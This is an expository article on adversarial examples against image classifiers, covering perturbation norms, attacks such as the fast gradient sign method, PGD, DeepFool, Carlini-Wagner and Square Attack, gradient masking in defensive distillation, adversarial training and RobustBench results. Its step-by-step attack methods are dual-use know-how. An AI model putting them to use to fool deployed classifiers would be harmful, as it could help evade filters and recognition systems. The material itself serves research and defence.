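# Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers: Crafted Noise, Camera Angle, Skewing and Verification

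## Image classifiers, pixel distances and the definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) now labels it wrongly, although a person would still give it the same label. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the panda looks the same to the eye. The pattern changed each value in the image by 0.007 on the network's own scale, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

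### Images, scores and the margin

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A grey pixel holds one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 puts every number between 0 and 1. Writing them all in one long row then turns the picture into a vector, a point $x$ in $[0,1]^n$, where $n$ is the number of values. Four public collections of labelled images recur throughout the research:

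- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, so $n = 784$.
- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures in ten classes such as automobile, bird and frog. At 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, $n = 3{,}072$. The test set has 10,000 images.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark: photographs of road signs in 43 classes.
- ImageNet: the large collection of colour photographs behind the panda example, usually in 1,000 classes.

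A classifier takes the vector $x$ and computes one score per class, $s_1(x), \dots, s_K(x)$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most networks also pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the "confidence" percentages, and they measure how far one score is above the rest, not how often the network is right.

The margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

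$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x).$$

If a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.8. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) formulate the attacker's task as making the margin as negative as possible within a limit on how much the picture can change.

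The published percentages bound the panda's margin, because under softmax the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their percentages. Before the change, the margin was at least ln(57.7/42.3), about 0.3, since no rival class could hold more than the remaining 42.3%. Afterwards it was at most ln(0.7/99.3), about −5. The invisible alteration therefore pushed the margin well past zero, the point at which the label changes.

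### The two conditions

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, and an altered version $x'$. The altered version is an adversarial example if

1. the true label of $x'$ is still $y$, and
2. the classifier's answer for $x'$ is some other class.

Authors usually also require that the classifier labelled the original image correctly, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does. Otherwise the alteration would not have caused the error.

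Running the classifier is enough to check the second condition. The first is harder to check because it depends on human judgement. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier as an approximation, learned from a finite set of examples, of a function that represents human perception. Nobody can write that function down, so an image classifier has no formal specification of the usual kind. The paper instead assumes that each image sits in a region where every other image looks the same to a person, and defines that region by distance. The region is a norm ball, which contains all images within a chosen distance, epsilon ($\varepsilon$), of the original. A program can then check the first condition by calculating the distance between the original and the changed image, without asking a person.

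This convenience has strongly influenced the field. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) still introduces adversarial examples with a picture of a panda and an altered version a very small distance away. But the idea of an adversarial example never required a small distance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no consistent definition in the literature and preferred a much broader one that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They also separated changes that a viewer cannot detect from changes that only preserve the content. Their example of the latter is a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers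 will tolerate the changes as long as they can still follow the fight.

The two-condition definition covers both the panda and the pirate's cropped video, but a norm ball of any modest size includes only the panda. Skewed photographs and shifted cameras therefore need separate treatment.

### Four ways to measure a change

The change is $\delta = x' - x$, computed value by value. If an image has four grey pixels with the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) and someone alters them to (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90), then $\delta$ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). The four usual measures of the size of $\delta$ are as follows.

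| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | the largest change to any single value | 0.04 |
| $L_2$ | straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016}$ = 0.05 |
| $L_1$ | the sum of all changes, ignoring signs | 0.07 |
| $L_0$ | the number of values that changed | 2 |

(Strictly speaking $L_0$ is not a norm, since doubling the change leaves the count as it was. Everyone calls it one anyway.)

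The choice of norm determines what kind of alteration an attacker will find. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker may as well change all of them. An $L_1$ limit caps the total change across all values, and attackers tend to concentrate it on a few. According to Biggio and Roli, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks alter all pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur, while $L_1$ attacks change a few pixels a lot, which looks like grains of salt and pepper.

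### The budget of 8/255

The most common test setting is CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks, has 98 entries for this setting and 20 for CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a limit of 4/255.

In decimals 8/255 is about 0.031, so each colour value may rise or fall by up to eight of its 256 levels. The four-pixel change above would break this limit, because its largest entry is 0.04. The $L_2$ length of an allowed change is greatest when every one of the 3,072 values moves by the full amount:

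$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74.$$

That is about three and a half times the leaderboard's $L_2$ limit of 0.5, so the $L_\infty$ ball contains images that the $L_2$ ball leaves out. The $L_2$ ball also contains images outside the $L_\infty$ ball, because an attacker limited only by $L_2$ distance can change a single colour value by half its range, about sixteen times what the $L_\infty$ limit permits.

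The same arithmetic for $L_1$ gives a maximum of about 96. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests, uses $L_1$ budgets between 1 and 10. A budget of 10 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by only about 0.8 of a level.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a principled reason for an $L_\infty$ limit. An 8-bit file discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier's answer should not change over differences smaller than that. The reasoning is sound, but it only covers changes smaller than one level. For MNIST they used a much larger limit, 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. Neither argument supports a limit of 8/255, or eight levels, on colour photographs. That limit rests on a looser sense that the picture still looks much the same, and Gilmer and colleagues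 noted in 2018 that the perturbations in recent papers were usually large enough to see.

### The discovery in 2013

Two groups found gradient-made adversarial examples in 2013, and neither set out to make invisible changes. The first group came from computer security, where spammers had long been evading filters. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up weighted evidence. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, would be harder to fool.

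Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested that hope in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their method repeatedly changes a sample in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. They demonstrated it on a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a straight boundary between two classes, trained on 100 handwritten digits to tell 3 from 7. Their $L_1$ limit allowed 5,000 grey levels of change in total, or about six per pixel on average. The machine classified the altered 3 as a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled a 7.

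The serious target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but can hardly remove any. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear machine. Neural networks resisted the plain method, mostly because their score was so flat that the search had no slope to follow. The group then added a term that pulls the sample towards typical harmless files, and the networks gave way too. (In the digit demonstration the same term produced something like a blend of a 3 and a 7. Whether its true label is still "3" is debatable, so it may fail the first condition.)

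Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. For a given image, they searched for the change with the smallest $L_2$ length that would produce a chosen wrong label, while keeping every value between 0 and 1. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected the search to alter backgrounds or the shapes of objects. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and the group found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They named the results "adversarial examples". In one set of pictures of various objects, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the originals correctly but labelled every altered version "ostrich". Over 64 such images, the average distortion was about 0.0065 per value, less than two levels out of 256.

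Two of their comparisons show that adversarial examples exploit more than a general weakness to noise or the accidents of one training run. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, while crafted changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. The group also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, then tested the second on adversarial examples made for the first. At their original strength, these examples caused an error rate of only 5.9%. Enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, they caused 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks therefore share part of the weakness, though at the smallest distortions most of it is not shared.

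### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated set of attacks with a stated budget. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. All four can miss an adversarial example that exists, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness.

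Certified accuracy approaches the same quantity from below. It is the share of test images for which a program has proved that no change in the stated set can alter the correct answer. Such a proof can fail for an image that is in fact safe. For the same images and the same budget, therefore,

$$\text{certified} \le \text{true robustness} \le \text{robust} \le \text{clean}.$$

Szegedy and colleagues already had the idea of a certificate in 2013. They calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change to its input, and pointed out that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist. But the eight bounds they list multiply to nearly 800,000, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

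In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It classifies 9,360 of 10,000 test images correctly, and AutoAttack breaks 1,832 of those, leaving 7,528. A better attack would break an unknown number of the remaining images. The leaderboard's 98 entries average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, 12 points above the entries' clean average, but some of that gap comes from comparing different network designs. The gap shrinks to 7.6 points when the entries are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

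Attack papers often use a different denominator, which makes their percentages easy to misread. For example, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) excludes images that a model already misclassifies, leaving 8,706 of 10,000 for one CIFAR-10 model trained against $L_1$ attacks. If an attack fooled the model on half of those, its robust accuracy over all 10,000 images would be about 43.5%, not 50%.

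An accuracy of 100% on attacked images is not the right target either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading network had got wrong. Using their answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of these images invalid because the attack had spoiled the picture for human viewers too, so the first condition no longer held. If people labelled correctly all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. That assumption favours the people, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

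## How adversarial noise is computed

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until a number called the loss becomes small. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind training, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It can do the same for each pixel just as easily, and most attacks use this to change the image so that the loss goes up, while keeping the weights fixed.

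### One step along the sign of the gradient

Write $J(x)$ for the loss on an image $x$ with its correct label. The gradient $g$ is a list of slopes, one for each value in the image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack behind the panda picture from this approximation. Since an $L_\infty$ limit caps each value separately, the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where the slope is positive, raise the value by $\varepsilon$. Where it is negative, lower it by $\varepsilon$. Either way the term adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, and the best change is

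$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{which raises the loss by about } \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

With slopes of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.8) and a limit of 0.03, the change is (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) and the loss rises by about 0.03 × 1.6 = 0.048. Only the sign of each slope affects the change. (Under an $L_2$ limit the best change is proportional to $g$ itself, so pixels with steep slopes move furthest.)

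This fast gradient sign method needs one run of backpropagation per image. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a type built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The straight-line approximation holds only near the original image. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a standard network of the time. The smallest limits tested, starting at 2 levels out of 256, already halved the accuracy. Accuracy then hardly changed until the limit reached 32 levels, because the slopes at the original image are a poor guide to the loss further away. It came close to zero only at 128 levels, where people could not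 recognise the pictures either.

### Worst-case noise and random noise

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, which makes the effect of the noise easy to calculate by hand. Take the cat picture from the previous section, with its margin of 1.8 over "dog". Suppose that the margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and that the limit is 8/255, or 0.0314. (The sum ignores the fact that black pixels cannot get darker.)

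The worst-case noise moves every value in the harmful direction, so all the effects add up:

$$3072 \times 0.05 \times 0.0314 \approx 4.8.$$

Random noise of the same pixel size moves each value up or down by 0.0314 on the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel. Their average is zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.05 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.087.$$

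When all the weights are the same size, the attack changes the margin $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as much as random noise typically does, whatever that size and the limit are. The attack takes the margin from 1.8 to −3.0, while random noise nearly always leaves it between 1.6 and 2.0. To bring the margin down to zero, the attacker needs to change each value by about three levels. Random noise would need about 166 levels per value for its typical effect to be that large, which would ruin the picture. The ratio is smaller if the weights vary in size, and is about 44 if they follow a bell curve.

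*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out when the square-root rule still applies to deep networks, which are not linear. It measures noise by its $L_2$ length and proves that, if the boundary between two classes is not too sharply curved, a change in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial change to change the label. For an ImageNet network that factor is about 400. The paper also shows an image of a cauliflower that is classified as an "artichoke" after either kind of noise is added, and the random noise needed is plainly visible.

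Their main measurements cover an intermediate case, in which the noise could use only a random 1% of the available dimensions. They searched for the smallest successful change within that limit. The theory predicts a change $\sqrt{100}$ = 10 times as long as the unrestricted one. Across four networks, with 1,000 images each, the measured average was 4% to 10% above that prediction. So an attacker who controls a small, random share of the dimensions still does far better than chance. In one demonstration, they built the noise entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated at many sizes and positions. The picture looked unchanged, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

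Training with random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of digits altered with gradient-sign noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without added noise. Training on digits altered with gradient-sign noise reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

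### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues dealt with the shrinking usefulness of the slopes by taking many small steps and calculating new slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and turned the procedure into the standard test of robustness, under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) With an $L_\infty$ limit it works as follows:

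1. Start at a random image inside the norm ball.
2. Calculate the gradient there, and move every value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope's sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball: any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to the edge of its permitted range, and every value stays between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. If there is time, begin again from another random image and keep the best result.

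In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x^t))\big).$$

A value that starts at level 100 under a limit of 8 can range from 92 to 108. If a random start puts it at 105, one step of 2 levels takes it to 107. The next step takes it to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The value stays there as long as its slope is positive. If changes elsewhere in the picture turn the slope negative, it goes back down to 106. The one-step method would have set it to 108 and left it there.

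Under an $L_2$ limit, the projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length. An $L_1$ limit needs a more elaborate calculation. An attack's success can also depend heavily on when the attacker enforces the limits. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) combined an $L_1$ limit with a cap on the change to any single value. Enforcing both limits after every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than clipping the finished noise to the cap. Clipping at the end discards part of the change when the search can no longer redistribute it to other pixels.

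PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist, and 100,000 points is a very small sample of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

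### The smallest successful change

PGD sets a limit on the size of the change to an image and searches within that limit for a change that makes the classifier err. Another family of attacks looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

With two classes and a linear classifier, the shortest distance from an image to the boundary is the margin divided by the $L_2$ length of the weights. For the cat above, that is 1.8 / (0.05 × 55.4), or about 0.65. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the same formula repeatedly to a deep network. It replaces each class's score with a linear approximation at the current image, calculates the distance to the boundary with every rival class, and moves the image to the nearest one. If the real network's label has not changed, it repeats these steps from the new image. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image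 just across the boundary.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ length, against 4.7% for the gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool, because the gradient sign method is designed to keep the $L_\infty$ change small, and the DeepFool experiments used one limit for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison, since it also minimises $L_2$ length. On one CIFAR-10 network, it changed images by 2.4%, against 2.3% for DeepFool. DeepFool's main advantage over this search was speed, as it took about one second per image compared with more than 50 seconds.

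The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is slower and more thorough. It aims for a particular wrong class $t$ and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} s_i(x') - s_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

The term $f$ is positive while any other class scores higher than the target class, and zero otherwise. The constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the distance from the original image. If $c$ is too low, the image never changes class. If it is too high, the search moves to the first misclassification it can reach and does little to keep the distance small. The attack uses binary search to try 20 values of $c$, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. It keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and searching over $w$, which can be any real number.

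Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$ and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The worst was cross-entropy, which had been the usual choice. In their most extreme example, they made Inception v3 mislabel ImageNet pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which shifts its value by one level out of 256.

A minimal-distance attack also gives more information than one run of PGD, which has to be repeated for each budget. Once the attack has found the smallest successful change for every test image, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest change exceeds that budget. Like PGD, a minimal-distance attack gives only an upper bound on true robustness.

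### Noise without gradients, and noise that works more than once

Many attackers cannot run backpropagation on their target and can only submit images and read the outputs. Estimating the slopes by nudging one value at a time would take 3,073 queries for a single step on a CIFAR-10 image. Square Attack, a widely used alternative, does not use slopes. It shifts the values in a randomly chosen square of the image by the full budget and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, notes that on conventional networks such attacks usually succeed less often than gradient attacks, but that they expose false robustness where gradients are unreliable.

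Attackers can also compute adversarial images without querying the target. They train their own network, use its gradients to alter the images, and then send the results to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Kurakin and colleagues altered a photograph of a washing machine without access to the classifier in a phone app, then printed the original and the altered versions. The app recognised the original print but mislabelled the altered ones.

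Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the noise is computed on a substitute network. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A seven-step PGD attack on the network itself cut that to 50.0%. Images made by the same attack on an independently trained copy cut it only to 64.2%, and images made on a copy with ordinary training barely lowered it, to 86.0%. Transfer therefore depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target, including how each was trained.

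A single pattern of noise can also work on many images. In a linear classifier the slopes are the same for every image, so the worst-case pattern is too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then added one fixed pattern, at a strength of 0.25, to images of one digit and subtracted it from images of the other, which raised the error rate to 99%. In a deep network the slopes vary from image to image, so the attacker needs a compromise pattern, called a universal perturbation. The usual method goes through images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the method adds the smallest further change that succeeds, which DeepFool can compute, and then shrinks the pattern back within the budget.

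### How weak attacks overstate robustness

A weak attack fails on many images regardless of the classifier, which inflates the measured robust accuracy. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

The error becomes much larger when a defence happens to disable the gradient. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened percentages of an earlier network instead of plain labels. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to the very large scores that distillation produces.

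To see why the size of the scores matters, suppose every score is multiplied by 100. No label changes, but the cat's margin over "dog" grows from 1.8 to 180. Softmax then gives "dog" a probability of about $e^{-180}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed loss and all its slopes are then exactly zero, so the attack cannot use them to choose how to change the image. Once Carlini and Wagner had scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes, a standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their minimal-distance attacks, which use the scores before softmax, succeeded on 100%.

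The 2014 results of Goodfellow and colleagues show a hint of the same problem. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the gradient-sign examples made for it, but 19.6% of those made for the network without adversarial training. An attacker who knows a network can still use noise made for another, so this knowledge should never make an attack worse. A direct attack is therefore too weak if it causes fewer errors than noise transferred from another network.

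AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, guards against these failures by combining four attacks that need no tuning. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy;
- the same search with a ratio of score differences in place of the cross-entropy, aimed at one wrong class at a time. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores no longer hide the slopes;
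- FAB, a minimal-distance attack that, like DeepFool, works from straight-line approximations of the boundary;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) indirectly supports using long attacks. The study recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. With ordinary training, most failures came right after the first step. A network trained to resist changes of 0.1 failed early on some images and only after many steps on others. A shorter attack would have counted the network as robust on the images that took many steps.

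Durgule's main finding, that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, is less convincing. It rests on two adversarially trained networks that had similar loss curves, ending at 0.39 and 0.44, but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. The curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, however, and those accuracies from attacks with a limit of 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks score 72.98% and 75.26%, about as close as their curves. The experiment is better evidence that a network can withstand attacks at one limit and fail at twice that limit.

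### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and finds the change that increases the loss on this image the most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives ordinary training.

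The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the images with the results, and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating the attacked images as fixed during the update. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum, and neither holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the group's experiments. With a seven-step attack, each update takes eight runs of backpropagation instead of one.

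The success of adversarial training depends on the strength of the inner attack, which generates the training examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the gradient sign method at a large limit, it learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks did better, and the best MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the group's strongest attack at a limit of 0.3.

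On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figure was the 45.8% given above. The same design was less accurate on clean images after adversarial training (87.3%) than after ordinary training (95.2%).

If the true inner maximum for an image is small, no change to that image within the budget can fool the network. But PGD can only underestimate this maximum, so adversarial training gives no guarantee, and certified accuracy requires a different kind of calculation.

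### The best robust accuracies in 2026

All the leading models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. In July 2026 Bunzel compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary classifiers in four settings. One setting uses CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Setting | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary classifier | Average clean-accuracy cost, similar designs |
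|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column averages over all the entries in a setting, not just the top model. On ImageNet, Bunzel found an ordinary network of the same design for each of the 30 entries. For many CIFAR entries, only a related design was available, so those figures are rougher. The rows also differ in difficulty, because the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR one but the classifier must choose among 1,000 classes.

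The top model in every row uses MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. Bunzel dates the newest model on the leaderboard to 2024, so these records are about two years old.

Wang reports a higher figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Replacing the last layer of an already robust network raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28% because Wang used a different test. The new layer compares each image with class averages computed partly from other images in the same batch, and it involves abrupt choices that make the gradient unreliable. Wang therefore attacked smoother substitutes for the network and then added Square Attack. This approach is reasonable, but it differs from the leaderboard's procedure. On ImageNet at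 4/255, Wang's best result was 60.6% on a sample of 5,000 images, below the leaderboard's 62.12%.

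## Why misclassified images lie so close to correctly classified ones

The attacks in the previous section are designed to return images near the original, so the published examples are close partly because of how they were found. The more important finding is that nearly every image has a misclassified image within such a small distance of it.

Changing each value in a CIFAR-10-sized image by at most 8/255 moves the image an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.74. This is about a thirteenth of the typical distance between two images whose values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. Each of the 3,072 values adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two such images, which gives a total of 512 and a distance of about 22.6. An explanation has to account for why misclassified images lie so close to correctly classified ones, and why random noise of the same size almost never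 causes the same errors.

### Isolated points or connected regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability that random sampling would hardly ever hit. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

The comparison with the rational numbers cannot hold literally, because the rational numbers contain no interval, while adversarial examples can fill whole regions. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class leads by a clear amount at one image, it also leads throughout a small ball around that image. Every such adversarial example therefore lies in a region with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Goodfellow and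 colleagues held that errors fill contiguous stretches along the gradient-sign direction.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how widely such a region spreads around an image by looking for many successful changes at right angles to one another. Suppose the loss changes linearly, and moving directly along the gradient reaches the boundary after using a share $\alpha$ of the budget. A change in another direction, using the full budget, succeeds if its component along the gradient is at least as long as that direct move. The squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular changes can succeed. If the direct move takes a fifth of the budget, the limit is 25.

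On MNIST, with an $L_2$ budget of 5, researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular changes per image that fooled a fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the successful changes, at the full budget, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15 changes fooled the first and 2 of these also fooled the second. These counts depend on the budget as much as on the network, since they grow with the square of the budget. A budget of 2.5 would leave about 11 of the 44 changes. A budget of 5 is also large, because it changes a typical pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

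A large connected region can still be almost impossible to hit by chance. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) bounds the probability that a random change from a ball of radius $\delta$ crosses a boundary at distance $t$. For a flat boundary the bound is

$$\tfrac12\left(1 - (t/\delta)^2\right)^{n/2}.$$

The cat from the previous section lies 0.65 from the "dog" boundary. In a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1.74 around it, less than one part in $10^{100}$ of the volume is misclassified, even though that part is a single solid slice. Adversarial examples are rare, as Szegedy and colleagues said, but they need not lie in pockets.

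### Near-linear scores in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this closeness to the near-linearity of the scores, which lets thousands of tiny effects add up, as they did for the cat. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested this idea in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) by letting PGD change only a random subset of each image's values and measuring how much larger a budget the attack needed.

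For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and margin $m(x)$, the smallest successful change confined to a set $V$ of values has size

$$\frac{|m(x)|}{\|w_V\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the attacker and $w_V$ holds only the weights in $V$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, $q$ is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights in $V$. A random tenth of the values holds about a tenth of that sum, so the attacker needs ten times the budget. Under an $L_2$ limit the factor is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. In general, success should depend only on $\varepsilon\,(d/n)^{1/q}$, where $d$ is the number of values that the attacker controls.

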